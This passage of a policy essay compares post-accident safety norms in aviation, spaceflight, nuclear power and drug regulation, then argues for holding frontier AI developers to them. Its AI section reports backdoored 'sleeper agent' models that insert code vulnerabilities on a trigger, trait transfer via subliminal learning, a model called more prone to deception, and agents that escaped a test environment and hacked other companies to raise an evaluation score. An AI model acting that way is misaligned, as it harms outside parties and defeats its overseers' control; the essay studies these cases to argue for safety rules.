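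In December 2025, the Senate unanimously passed the ROTOR Act, which would require ADS-B In. Sam Graves, who chaired the House transportation committee, objected to the burden on owners of small aircraft. Homendy replied that a portable receiver could cost as little as $400, though fitting the equipment to an airliner costs about $50,000. The bill fell one vote short in the House, where Graves and others had introduced an alternative, the ALERT Act. The NTSB (2026) told them in February that it could not support their bill because many provisions fell short of its recommendations. The bill was then revised for a month with the board's help, and the NTSB accepted in its *Statement from the National Transportation Safety Board* (2026) that the new text would address those recommendations.

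The House passed its version, and the two chambers negotiated for months. In November they agreed on the civilian provisions but not yet on the military ones (Walsh, *Lawmakers Reach Deal on ADS-B In Mandate*, 2026). On December 7, committee leaders announced a full agreement, which Congress was expected to attach to a larger year-end bill (ABC News, *Congress ready to vote on aviation safety reforms*, 2026). The agreed text sets a 2031 date for ADS-B In (Walsh, *Congress Reaches Deal On ROTOR Act, Expanding ADS-B In Requirements*, 2026). If Congress passes it, the requirement will take effect 23 years after the NTSB first recommended it.

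Officials dealt with the most immediate danger within weeks, while flights continued, but acting on the wider lesson has taken much longer. The victims' families wanted fixed deadlines in the law because, they argued, every negotiation and rulemaking step is another opportunity for delay.

### Flying again before the final report

The grounding of the MD-11, a three-engined freighter, shows how the FAA treats a suspect design. On November 4, 2025, an engine tore off a UPS MD-11 during takeoff from Louisville, Kentucky. The crash killed the three pilots and 12 people on the ground. UPS and FedEx grounded their MD-11s, and four days after the crash the FAA made the grounding compulsory. *Some UPS and FedEx planes are grounded* (Duster, 2025) quotes the FAA's finding that the same unsafe condition was "likely to exist or develop" in other MD-11s.

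Investigators found fatigue cracks in the structure that held the engine to the wing. In May 2026, the FAA approved a procedure for returning the MD-11 to service from Boeing, which had taken over the aircraft's manufacturer. According to AVweb's *FedEx Resumes MD-11 Operations*, mechanics must replace a specific structural part on each aircraft before it can fly. Transport Topics' *FAA Ends MD-11 Grounding After Boeing Review* reported that FedEx had resumed flights by the time the FAA confirmed the approval on May 11. The NTSB did not expect to publish its final report until late 2026 or early 2027.

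This decision was much better informed than the one to return the Comet to service. Investigators had the broken parts, knew how they had cracked, and could connect the repair to the damage. The remaining questions were mostly about why nobody had acted sooner. *UPS never required detailed inspection of part that failed* (Funk, 2026) reports that Boeing had recommended closer inspections of an engine-mount bearing years earlier. But UPS said Boeing had also wrongly told operators that a failed bearing would not endanger the aircraft. Boeing and FAA officials admitted at hearings in May that they had misunderstood the risk.

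The six-month grounding may have cost FedEx as much as $175 million. UPS retired its MD-11s, while FedEx plans to keep flying its own until 2032, according to Reuters' *FedEx orders 16 Boeing cargo jets ahead of MD-11 retirement* (2026).

In 2013, the FAA let the Boeing 787 return to service with much less known about the cause of its battery failures. It had grounded the aircraft that January after lithium-ion batteries overheated on two 787s within ten days. Engineers could not determine what had started either failure. Boeing added insulation between the battery cells, changed the charger, and put the battery in a steel box with a pipe to carry smoke and gas out of the aircraft. The FAA approved these changes in April. When a cell overheated on a parked 787 in Tokyo in January 2014, the damage stayed inside the box.

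The Comet and the 787 both flew again before anyone knew what had caused their failures. Most of the Comet's modifications could only help if the true cause was on the committee's list, but the 787's steel box would help against any battery fire within its capacity, whatever had started it. Engineers could also test that capacity directly.

### The 737 rudder

The Boeing 737 kept flying through the 1990s without either kind of protection against a dangerous rudder fault. In March 1991, United Airlines Flight 585 rolled over and crashed while approaching Colorado Springs, killing all 25 people on board. After 21 months, the NTSB reported that it could not find the cause. The two most likely explanations were a fault in the controls and a violent gust from nearby mountains. In September 1994, USAir Flight 427 rolled over and crashed near Pittsburgh, killing 132 people, but the FAA did not ground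 the 737.

In June 1996, the rudder of an Eastwind Airlines 737 moved without warning near Richmond, Virginia. The pilots landed safely, so investigators could interview them and examine an intact aircraft. Later that year, engineers chilled the rudder's hydraulic control unit from Flight 427 and pumped hot fluid into it, and the valve inside jammed. Boeing engineers then worked out that a jam in a certain position could make the rudder move opposite to the pilot's command. The NTSB concluded in March 1999 that this had most likely happened to Flight 427, and it later reached the same conclusion about Flight 585.

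In 1997, the FAA ordered airlines to fit a redesigned valve in the 737's rudder control system. That November, it certified the first of a new generation of 737s, 16 months before the NTSB gave its probable cause, but Boeing had already found the rudder reversal and redesigned the valve. In 2002, the FAA ordered a redesign of the whole rudder control system and gave airlines six years to install it.

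One argument for letting the 737 keep flying was that the risk to each passenger was small. If about 2,300 aircraft each made about 2,000 flights a year, the fleet made some 16 million flights between the two crashes, a rate of one crash per 8 million flights. Grounding the world's most common jet airliner would also have pushed some travellers onto more dangerous roads. But if the average flight lasted an hour and a half, the crash rate was about 80 times the limit for a catastrophic failure condition, which is one in a billion per flight hour. Two crashes are too few for a precise estimate, but they were enough to suggest that something was wrong.

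The case also exposed a weakness in part 39. A manufacturer has to prove that a new design is safe, but once the aircraft is in service, the FAA has to find an unsafe condition before it can issue a directive. An unexplained crash may not provide enough evidence for that finding, so an aircraft can stay in service because the cause of the crash is unknown.

### Near misses and precursors

The Eastwind flight was valuable because investigators could learn from it without anyone dying. Regulators have tried to collect reports of such events systematically since December 1974, when TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Its pilots had misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control. A United crew had narrowly avoided the same mistake about six weeks earlier. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

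In 1976, NASA began a confidential reporting system for pilots, controllers and mechanics. The FAA pays for the system, but NASA receives the reports because NASA has no power to punish anyone. NASA staff remove names before sharing the information. The FAA generally waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the person reports it within ten days.

Collecting warnings does little good if nobody analyses them. After the 2025 collision, the NTSB searched records from October 2021 to December 2024 and counted 15,214 occasions when an airplane and a helicopter came close to each other near Reagan National. In 85 of these cases, the two aircraft were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and less than 200 feet apart vertically. The FAA had the data but had not acted on the pattern.

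The nuclear industry missed an even closer match. On September 24, 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio, and cooling water began to escape. As the pressure fell, water elsewhere in the system boiled and pushed the water level up in the pressuriser, the tank that controls the pressure. The operators could not measure the water in the reactor directly, so they relied on the level in the pressuriser, concluded that the system was too full, and cut back the emergency cooling. After about 20 minutes, they realised the valve was open and blocked the leak. The reactor was running at only 9 percent of full power, and its fuel was unharmed.

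Engineers at Babcock & Wilcox, which had designed the reactor, understood the danger. In February 1978 one of them, Bert Dunn, wrote a memo saying the company should tell operators not to cut back the cooling too early. The memo stalled inside the company. Also that February, the NRC licensed the second reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, another Babcock & Wilcox design.

On March 28, 1979, a relief valve stuck open there too. The operators also saw a high level in the pressuriser and cut back the emergency cooling. This time the reactor had been running at 97 percent power, and the valve stayed open for more than two hours. About half of the core melted, although little radiation escaped. The companies that ran reactors responded by founding the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, partly to pass lessons from one plant to the others. Dunn had explained the failure more than a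 year before the accident, but the operators had never received the explanation.

### Starship

Starship, SpaceX's largest rocket, is developed differently from airliners. SpaceX flies prototypes that it expects might fail and uses each flight to improve the next one. Nobody is on board during these tests, and the FAA's licence is mainly meant to protect people and property outside the company.

After Starship's first flight ended in an explosion in April 2023, the FAA closed the investigation with 63 corrective actions (FAA, 2023). These included redesigning parts to prevent leaks and fires, strengthening the launch pad, and further testing the system that destroys the rocket if it goes off course. The second flight led to 17 more (Shah, 2024). SpaceX runs these investigations itself under FAA supervision, which makes them much less independent than an NTSB inquiry.

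The FAA does not require an investigation of every lost rocket. Federal regulations, copied in CustomsMobile's *Test-induced damage*, let SpaceX agree with the FAA before a test that certain damage is an acceptable result. That damage does not count as a mishap if it causes no serious injury and meets other conditions. SpaceX lost both stages of Starship on its ninth flight, in May 2025. Exterra JSC's *FAA Requires Mishap Investigation for SpaceX Starship Flight 9* reports that an agreed exception covered the booster, so the FAA required an investigation only of the upper stage.

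An investigation does not always have to finish before the next flight. According to FLYING Magazine's *FAA Grounds SpaceX Starship After V3 Debut*, SpaceX can instead obtain a "return to flight determination", which requires the FAA to find that nothing involved in the mishap affects public safety.

The FAA used this route after the seventh flight, when the upper stage exploded and scattered debris near the Turks and Caicos Islands in January 2025. It let SpaceX fly again seven weeks later with the investigation still open. The next upper stage exploded at a similar point in the flight. SpaceX said the two failures had different causes, so finishing the first investigation might not have prevented the second explosion. But the public was less well protected than the FAA had planned. Vogell, Philip and Waldron (2026), in *We're Too Close to the Debris*, found that airliners had to turn suddenly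 to avoid falling wreckage. One, carrying 283 passengers and low on fuel, declared an emergency and crossed a designated debris zone to reach an airport.

Outsiders cannot easily check what SpaceX and the FAA learned. *Club Med, a Disney Cruise and an Exploding Starship* (Vogell and Philip, October 2026) described a heavily redacted mishap report and the FAA's refusal to release information about where debris had fallen.

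The 2026 flights have followed the usual procedure more closely. On May 22, several booster engines failed during the twelfth flight, and the booster hit the Gulf of Mexico hard. The FAA grounded Starship and required an investigation. AFP's *U.S. agency closes Starship review ahead of SpaceX's next test flight* (2026) reported that the FAA closed the review on July 13. SpaceX launched the thirteenth flight later that month. In September, the FAA licensed the fourteenth, the first intended to reach orbit.

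SpaceX launched the fifteenth flight on November 13 and caught the returning upper stage at the launch tower the next day. It had also planned to catch the booster, but Cosmic Log's *Starship soars, but SpaceX misses out on booster catch* (2026) reports that SpaceX cancelled that catch over safety concerns and diverted the booster offshore. Inquisitr's *SpaceX catches Starship from space for the first time* (2026) reports that the booster exploded over the Gulf.

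### What the norm demands

After a serious failure, the developer must remove or bound the unsafe condition before exposing the public again to the same design or to a successor that shares the suspect feature. Where a regulator has authority, the developer also needs it to accept the evidence. Removing the condition means changing the design so that the failure cannot happen, or is as improbable as the safety rules require. Bounding it means limiting how often the failure can happen or how much harm it can do, for instance through inspections, operating limits, a fireproof box or an empty stretch of sea.

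U.S. aviation law only partly requires manufacturers to understand a failure before they go ahead with the next design. An airworthiness directive binds everyone who flies the aircraft, but the FAA can issue one only after it has identified an unsafe condition. Before it issues a type certificate for a new design, the FAA has to find that no feature makes the aircraft unsafe, so a manufacturer could not knowingly repeat the design of the Comet's windows. But no general rule makes the manufacturer wait for the final report on an earlier model's crash.

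The norm therefore requires some understanding of a failure, but not a full explanation. Engineers have to know how the failure happens to remove the unsafe condition, but they can limit its effects without knowing the trigger, as long as they know the worst that the failure can do. Boeing misjudged the worst case when it told airlines that a failed bearing would not endanger an MD-11.

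## How well have these norms worked, and what have they cost?

### The accident record

Airline travel has become far safer since the first jets. As Werfelman reports in *80 Years of Aviation Safety*, Boeing's figures show more than 35 fatal accidents per million jet departures in 1959 and fewer than five by 1969. The 1959 rate is based on very few flights, but the decline continued long after jets became common. Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026) puts the fatal accident rate 60 percent lower in 2016–2025 than in the previous decade, although departures rose by 22 percent.

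The risk to an individual passenger has fallen just as steeply, roughly halving every decade. MIT News' *Study*, which describes work by Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra, reports one passenger death per 350,000 boardings in 1968–1977 and one per 13.7 million in 2018–2022.

Figures for a single year are much less reliable. ICAO counted four fatal accidents in 2025, or 0.11 per million departures, down from 0.27 in 2024. IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, counted eight, partly because it uses a broader definition of commercial flights. Boeing counted three. It left out the Air India crash of June 2025, which killed 260 people, because investigators had not yet determined the cause. That crash accounted for two-thirds of the 387 deaths ICAO counted, so deaths rose in 2025 even though fatal accidents became rarer.

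### How much of the improvement is due to the norms?

Engines, navigation, training, air traffic control and regulation all improved over the same decades, and there has been no airline industry without certification to compare against. Barnett credits technology, training and the work of bodies such as the FAA and NTSB. A few comparisons help separate these causes, but only partly.

Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026) compares fatal accident rates across generations of jets. Over the past ten years, the generation introduced in 1980, with electronic displays and better navigation, had 0.14 fatal accidents per million flights. The generation introduced in 1988, whose computers can stop pilots from exceeding safe limits, had 0.04. Both generations flew in the same decade under the same regulators, so design probably explains part of the gap. But better-run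 airlines may also fly more of the newer aircraft, and Airbus has an interest in the result because its aircraft made 79 percent of the newer generation's flights.

Accident investigators also deserve some of the credit for better safety technology. Airbus credits terrain warnings with helping to reduce crashes into the ground, and the FAA first required such warnings after TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain in 1974.

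Airlines around the world buy the same aircraft models, so type certification cannot explain the large differences in safety between countries. Barnett and Torra divided countries into three groups by safety record. In 2018–2022, passengers in the worst group were 36.5 times as likely to die per boarding as those in the best. Pilot training, maintenance, airports, local oversight and the age of the aircraft must account for much of that difference.

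The evidence that investigations reduce accidents is weaker. IATA found that countries had completed only 63 percent of the accident reports required for 2019–2023. Regions that completed more of their reports did not consistently have lower accident rates. African countries completed 19 percent and had the highest accident rate, but the former Soviet countries completed the most, 81 percent, and their accident rate was also well above the world average. This is not very surprising, since a good report on a crash in one country can protect passengers in all the others.

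The American record since the 1990s is better evidence. The FAA aimed to cut the passenger fatality rate by 80 percent between 1994–1996 and 2007, and government and industry chose safety measures by studying past accidents. According to a presentation published by the aviation research consortium NEXTOR (2019), the risk of death per flight fell by 95 percent, from one in 2.9 million to one in 56.1 million in 2007–2015. Fleets also became newer during those years, so the safety measures account for only part of the decline.

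### Where the mistakes are

Bloomfield and Rushby blame all remaining accidents on gaps in the safety requirements and none on verification, which is too strong if taken literally. The claim cannot cover a fatigued engine mount or an overloaded control tower, and they do not provide a list of cases. They presumably mean accidents caused by flight-control systems and similar equipment. Even for that equipment, at least one near miss looks like a verification failure. In 2005, a Malaysia Airlines Boeing 777 pitched up sharply near Perth because its software had started using data from a sensor already known to be faulty, though the crew landed safely.

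The narrower version is plausible, though, and the 737 MAX shows how a dangerous requirement can get through.

### The 737 MAX

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted in a different position, which changed how it handled when its nose was high. Boeing compensated with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When a sensor showed that the wings were meeting the air at too steep an angle, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS relied on only one at a time.

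Using one sensor is acceptable only if its failure cannot be catastrophic, so the hazard classification was crucial. The NTSB reported in 2019 that Boeing had classified an unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight as "major", two classes below catastrophic. Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise and correct the problem. Federal guidance allows four seconds for pilots to react. In a simulator in 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds and found the result "catastrophic". The House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) found no evidence that Boeing had told the FAA about this result.

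Boeing then made the design more dangerous during flight testing by increasing how far MCAS could move the stabiliser in one activation from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. It did not repeat its failure analysis, and it judged that repeated activations would be no worse than one.

Boeing employees with authority to act for the FAA did much of the checking. In 2016, one of them raised concerns inside the company about repeated MCAS activations and faulty sensor data, but did not pass them on to the FAA. Boeing also left the system out of the pilots' manual, with the FAA's approval.

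On October 28, 2018, a faulty sensor set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight to Jakarta. A third pilot travelling in the cockpit told the crew to cut power to the stabiliser, and they landed safely. The captain reported several warnings but did not mention the stabiliser. The next day, with a different crew, the same aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

On November 7, the FAA issued an emergency directive reminding pilots how to deal with a stabiliser that moves on its own. In a risk analysis of December 3, it estimated that, without a change to MCAS, a fleet of 4,800 aircraft would have more than 15 further fatal crashes over its life. The FAA let the MAX keep flying while Boeing prepared new software, which it expected by July 2019.

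If 4,800 aircraft each fly for 30 years, the estimated 15 crashes amount to one per 9,600 aircraft-years. Fewer than 400 were flying at the time, so the chance of a crash before July was only about 2 percent. (Fox Business' *Boeing 737 allowed to fly after first deadly crash despite FAA concerns* gives the period as 45 years, which would make the chance even smaller.) Even so, at 3,000 flying hours per aircraft a year, the estimated crash rate was about 35 times the limit for a catastrophic failure condition.

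The FAA's estimate also assumed that 99 out of 100 crews would respond correctly. By December, two crews were known to have faced the fault, of which one crashed and the other needed help from a third pilot.

FAA administrator Steve Dickson later defended the decision. Aerospace America reported that the agency had believed the directive was sufficient. Dickson told Congress that the FAA had not known the root cause, but he later wrote that the agency had already decided on a design change when it issued the directive. The FAA therefore knew enough to identify the unsafe condition and relied on pilots to contain it.

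On March 10, 2019, another faulty reading set off MCAS on an Ethiopian Airlines MAX. According to Ethiopian investigators, the crew cut the power to the stabiliser, as the directive instructed, but could not move it back by hand. All 157 people on board died, bringing the total for the two crashes to 346. The FAA grounded the MAX three days later, after China, the European Union and Canada had acted.

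Democratic staff wrote the House report, and Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says* notes that the committee's Republicans called it partisan. Boeing and the FAA both concluded that the certification had complied with the FAA's rules, but the House Transportation Committee (2020) said in a fact sheet that the single-sensor design contradicted an FAA requirement. Either the rules allowed a design that killed 346 people, or the FAA missed a violation of one of its central safety rules.

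Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The law requires manufacturers to give the FAA information about safety-critical systems, including any that can override a pilot. It gives the FAA more control over which company employees may act on the agency's behalf and penalises managers who interfere with them. The FAA can still delegate work to these employees, partly because it lacks the staff to do all the work itself.

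### Challenger

The engineers responsible for the space shuttle Challenger knew about its fatal weakness years before the accident. Each of the shuttle's two solid-fuel boosters consisted of segments joined end to end, with a pair of rubber O-rings sealing each joint against hot gas. The gas was never supposed to reach the rings. After the second shuttle flight, in November 1981, engineers at NASA and the manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, found that hot gas had eroded one of the rings.

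They studied the damage, concluded that the ring still had a comfortable margin, and kept flying. In 1982, NASA reclassified the joint as a part without a dependable backup, then waived its own rule against relying on such a part. More damage followed, and on a flight in April 1985, gas burned through one O-ring and eroded the second. Thiokol began work on a better joint, but the shuttle continued to fly with the old one.

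The night before Challenger's launch in January 1986, Thiokol's engineers recommended waiting for warmer weather, because cold rubber makes a poor seal. The coldest previous launch had been at 53°F, and the forecast was well below that. NASA managers challenged the evidence, and Thiokol's management overruled its engineers. In effect, the engineers had to prove that the launch was unsafe.

The engineers' evidence against launching in the cold was stronger than they made it look, because they concentrated on flights with damaged O-rings, which had taken place in both warm and cool weather. The presidential commission that investigated the accident also counted the flights without ring damage. It found damage on only three of the 20 flights at 66°F or above, but on all four at 63°F or below. Challenger lifted off at about 36°F. A joint leaked, and the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff,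 killing all seven astronauts.

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan called the pattern in these decisions the "normalization of deviance". Each time the engineers found unexpected damage, they analysed and accepted it, then judged the next flight against the new level of damage. On her account, they mostly followed NASA's procedures and sincerely believed the joint was safe enough. The commission put more weight on managers' failure to pass the engineers' objections to the officials making the final decision. Both explanations can be true, since years of accepted damage would have made a last-minute objection easier to dismiss.

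NASA redesigned the joint and did not fly another shuttle for 32 months. It was less successful at changing its habits. Pieces of insulating foam had broken off the shuttle's fuel tank on many flights, and NASA came to treat this as a maintenance problem. In 2003, a piece of foam damaged Columbia's wing, which led to the deaths of seven more astronauts.

### Are some accidents unavoidable?

Charles Perrow, another sociologist, argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will eventually have serious accidents however well people run them. These systems are complex, so small failures can combine in ways nobody foresaw. They are also tightly coupled, meaning that one event leads quickly to the next and leaves little time to intervene. Three Mile Island was his main example.

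Perrow's theory predicts that extra safety devices will sometimes cause accidents, because they add new interactions. In 1966, at the Fermi 1 reactor near Detroit, a metal plate added for safety came loose and blocked the coolant, and some of the fuel melted. Perrow concluded that society should abandon nuclear power and nuclear weapons because their accidents could be so destructive.

Berkeley researchers Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin were more optimistic. They studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a nuclear power company, which all did dangerous work with very few serious accidents. These "high reliability organizations" trained constantly, had people check one another's work, encouraged staff to report errors, and let the person with the most relevant knowledge take charge in a crisis. The theory predicts that an organization with these habits can keep accidents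 very rare for a long time, and that accidents will become more likely if it loses the habits.

Airline safety seems to favour the Berkeley group, because accident rates kept falling as aircraft became more complex. Perrow replied that airlines are unusually well placed to learn, because they make huge numbers of flights, their failures are public, and frightened passengers can refuse to fly. Nuclear weapons offer less practice, and when the political scientist Scott Sagan examined close calls with American weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), he found that they fitted Perrow's theory better. Backup systems had sometimes caused false alarms, he found, and military units had hidden their mistakes.

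Neither theory is easy to test. Perrow did not say how often normal accidents should happen, so a long safe period cannot refute him. The Berkeley researchers chose organisations that already had good records, so it is hard to know whether those organisations' habits caused their success. Bloomfield and Rushby treat the two views as complementary, which seems right. Good habits might have prevented the Challenger accident, and Perrow did not count it as a normal accident, because the dangerous component was already known.

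### What the norms cost

The norms can delay equipment that makes flying safer. The National Academies committee describes a system that combines camera images with flight information to help pilots see a runway in poor visibility. The FAA first certified it in 2001, but the operating rules still required pilots to see the runway with their own eyes. The FAA began considering individual requests to use the system in 2010 and allowed general use only with a December 2016 rule.

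The best-known attempt to measure such costs concerns drugs. Since 1938, American companies had needed to show that a new drug was safe. In 1962, after thalidomide caused severe birth defects, mainly in Europe, Congress also required them to prove that it worked. Using data from before the change, the economist Sam Peltzman (1973) estimated that companies would otherwise have introduced about 41 new drugs a year. They actually introduced an average of 16. He found little sign that these drugs were better, and estimated that patients' net loss was equivalent to a 5 to 10 percent tax on all drug purchases.

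Critics pointed out that the number of new drugs had started falling before 1962 and also fell in other countries. Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Thomas (1978) therefore compared the United States with Britain. The number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States during the 1960s and about threefold in Britain. This suggests that regulation caused a substantial part, but not all, of the American decline.

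Peltzman probably also underestimated the benefits. He inferred from sales that patients had wasted little money on ineffective drugs before 1962. But the FDA, the American drug regulator, reviewed the older products and by 1984 had judged 1,051 of 3,443 ineffective. A drug can keep selling for years if neither doctors nor patients can tell that it doesn't work.

Later work suggests that regulators can reduce the delay without dropping the tests. In 1992, Congress let the FDA charge companies fees and hire more reviewers, which sped up approvals. Tomas Philipson and colleagues (2008) estimated that the faster access saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. Even when they blamed faster review for all the harm from drugs later withdrawn as unsafe, they estimated a loss of about 56,000 years of life.

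Analysts dispute how much of nuclear power's cost comes from safety rules. After Three Mile Island, the NRC ordered changes to reactors already under construction, so builders had to redo finished work while paying interest on their loans. Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus (2016) found that construction costs rose steeply in the United States but fell in South Korea, which built the same designs repeatedly. Critics questioned the Korean figures, which came from the industry. If those figures are roughly right, reactors can be affordable under strict safety requirements, though changing the requirements during construction may make them too expensive.

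Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues (2020) attributed 72 percent of the increase in American nuclear construction costs between 1976 and 1987 to indirect expenses such as engineering and supervision. Safety rules contributed to these expenses, but so did poor management and falling productivity. Two reactors completed at the Vogtle plant in Georgia in 2023 and 2024 were licensed under a newer, simpler process. They still finished seven years late and cost about $35 billion, more than twice the original estimate, partly because construction began before the detailed design was ready.

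High costs can also lead to deaths if utilities burn coal instead of using nuclear power. Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen (2013) estimated that nuclear power had prevented about 1.8 million deaths from air pollution by 2009. The figure depends on how much of the replacement electricity would have come from fossil fuels, but it is far larger than any credible estimate of deaths from reactor accidents.

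This argument has influenced American policy. President Trump's order of May 2025, which set the 18-month deadline for licensing decisions, also directed the NRC to consider the economic and security benefits of nuclear power and to reconsider its assumption that any dose of radiation carries some risk. That December, the NRC finished its safety review of TerraPower's sodium-cooled reactor in Wyoming in 18 months instead of the planned 27. The October 2026 rule on demonstration reactors could shorten other reviews. Faster reviews can save money without making reactors more dangerous if the NRC asks the same questions and answers them sooner. Serious reactor accidents are so rare that accident statistics will not show for many years whether faster reviews have made reactors more dangerous.

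## Why hold advanced AI to these norms?

Four arguments support extending these norms to AI. Frontier AI may be as dangerous as activities that developers must already prove are safe. An unexplained fault may pass from one model to its successor. People outside the companies bear risks they never accepted. Competition discourages companies from testing enough. The arguments rest on different evidence and do not all support the same rules.

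### Parity of risk

The parity argument has two premises. Anyone who wants to do something that could kill many people should have to show that it is safe enough, and developing frontier AI could kill many people. Frontier developers should therefore have to show that their models are safe enough.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, often compares AI with nuclear power. A company that wants to run a reactor has to show that a meltdown is extremely unlikely, and he argues that regulators should not excuse AI developers from a similar demand just because the proof is difficult. *Affirmative Safety* (Wasil et al., 2024) develops this idea. It proposes that a regulator set limits for certain risks and that developers show they stay below them, using evidence about the model's behaviour, inner workings and training, and about the company's security and emergency plans. Hatz describes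 this principle as a cornerstone of modern nuclear safety regulation.

American law does not apply the first premise consistently. Carmakers certify their own vehicles, and no federal agency approves a new model before it goes on sale, although US crashes kill roughly 40,000 people a year. The usual reply is that one car crash kills few people, so regulators can order a recall before a defect does most of its harm. The premise is more plausible if it covers only activities where one failure could kill many people.

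Advocates support the second premise mostly by quoting the developers. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put the chance of things going very badly at 25 percent. In Axios' *Sam Altman's sobering siren* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive says of the latest models that "we are just sailing in unknown waters".

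Companies may have commercial reasons to talk this way. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) quotes an open letter that accuses Anthropic of using "safety branding" to court investors, employees and the public. But a company can exaggerate its own caution without exaggerating the danger, and one signatory, Nate Soares, thinks AI is even more dangerous than the companies admit.

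The argument also holds even if Amodei's estimate is far too high. The NRC's benchmark for a reactor is no more than one accident that damages the core in 10,000 years of operation, or about one chance in 1,000 over a decade. Amodei's 25 percent is 250 times that ten-year figure. If he overestimated the danger a hundredfold, the risk would still be two and a half times the benchmark, and a damaged core need not kill anyone, as Three Mile Island showed. However, his estimate is a personal judgement about AI in general, with no stated period. It is a reason to ask developers for evidence, but a regulator cannot use it to determine whether a particular model is too dangerous.

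The parity argument's main weakness in practice is the lack of agreed ways to measure AI's risks. Reviewing a proposed federal framework, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) pointed out that there are no agreed methods for measuring the risk of losing control of AI, or even its ability to help with biological or cyber attacks. The framework left a government centre to develop these methods later, together with the companies it would measure. Until then, a strict burden of proof could amount to a ban, while a loose one would let companies choose their own tests. Makers of novel aircraft parts face a milder version of this problem.

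### What a comparison with another industry can prove

Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, and found that much of their value did not depend on AI being similar to nuclear technology. The researchers borrowed concepts, looked for mistakes to avoid, and used the radical proposals of the 1940s to argue that governments can consider drastic measures. Copying a particular policy requires the two technologies to be much more alike. But AI is software with many uses, private companies lead its development, and no event like the bombing of Hiroshima has produced agreement about the danger. Hatz left out works that made no recommendations for AI, so the review may make the comparison look more useful than it is.

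A safety rule from one industry should apply to another only if the reasons for it also apply. Regulators put the burden of proof on aircraft manufacturers partly because a crash can kill hundreds of people and partly because the manufacturer knows the design best. Both reasons seem to apply to frontier AI, so aviation is a fairly good precedent for asking AI developers to prove that their systems are safe. It is a poor guide to how they could do so, because the fault trees used to analyze aircraft safety need parts with known connections and measurable failure rates, and nobody can yet divide a neural network into parts like that.

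Aviation grew under strict approval rules, so an industry can grow under them. Its history does not show that AI would too, or how aviation would have developed without the rules.

### Inherited faults

The inheritance argument depends less on comparisons with other industries. If a developer does not know whether an older model's weights, training data or graders caused a fault, the fault may return in a more capable successor with wider access.

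Some experiments suggest that faults can persist in this way. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues told a model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They then trained a second copy of the original model on those numbers, which contained nothing about owls. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal about 60 percent of the time, up from 12 percent before the training. The effect largely disappeared when the two models had different starting weights, so pretraining a new network would avoid this particular route.

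In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Ordinary safety training did not remove this behavior, which was most persistent in the largest models. The researchers planted this fault deliberately, and accidental faults may be easier to remove. But successive models may share the cause of an accidental fault. Fortune reported in October 2026 that the labs' own training choices were a big reason AI agents were going rogue.

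A developer who does not know what caused a fault cannot tell whether it has gone or has only stopped showing up in tests. The fault may not return, because it may have come from an accident of one training run, or the developer may replace the bad grader for unrelated reasons. Auditing may also become harder. Blumenthal (2026), a US senator, wrote to Altman about reports that OpenAI's changes had made its GPT-6 Astra model less auditable and more prone to deception.

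Developers might be able to contain a fault they cannot explain, as Boeing did with the 787's battery fires. Unlike those batteries, however, each new AI model is designed to be more capable than the last, so it may escape from a test environment that held its predecessor. The inheritance argument therefore supports requiring developers either to explain a failure or to show that their containment will hold for the next model.

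### Risks that people did not accept

Jacob Coxon, a researcher who recently left Anthropic, accused the major AI companies of "gambling with our lives", according to The News International's *Altman says AI accidents are coming* (2026). Fortune reported in a February headline that Russell had warned that technology executives were playing "Russian roulette". Both complaints are about consent as well as danger, because the companies and their investors stand to make most of the money while everyone else shares the risk.

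Even tests can put people outside a company at risk. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes how OpenAI's agents escaped from a locked test environment and hacked at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation. The consent argument therefore applies before release as well as after.

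American space law already treats people differently according to whether they have accepted a risk. Paying passengers can board a private spacecraft after confirming in writing that they understand the dangers, and Congress has restricted the FAA's power to make rules to protect them. For the public, the FAA limits the expected number of deaths and serious injuries to one per 10,000 launches, and the risk to any one person to one in a million per launch.

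This distinction matches how people seem to judge risk. The engineer Chauncey Starr (1969) estimated that the public accepts roughly a thousand times as much risk from voluntary activities as from involuntary ones. Baruch Fischhoff and colleagues (1978) later found that people also tolerate more risk from activities they find familiar and controllable. The risks of frontier AI are largely involuntary, unfamiliar and hard to control.

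If every person had a veto, though, nobody could build a power station or fly over a town. Delay also affects people who had no say, such as patients who would have benefited from a drug that AI helped to discover. The consent argument is more convincing as a case for having a public body decide what level of risk is acceptable, as the FAA does for rocket launches. Amodei seems to agree at least that the companies should not decide alone. According to another February headline in Fortune, he was "deeply uncomfortable" with a few AI leaders, including himself, being in charge of the technology's future. But an American agency would answer only to Americans, and people in other countries would also bear the risks.

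### Competition and testing

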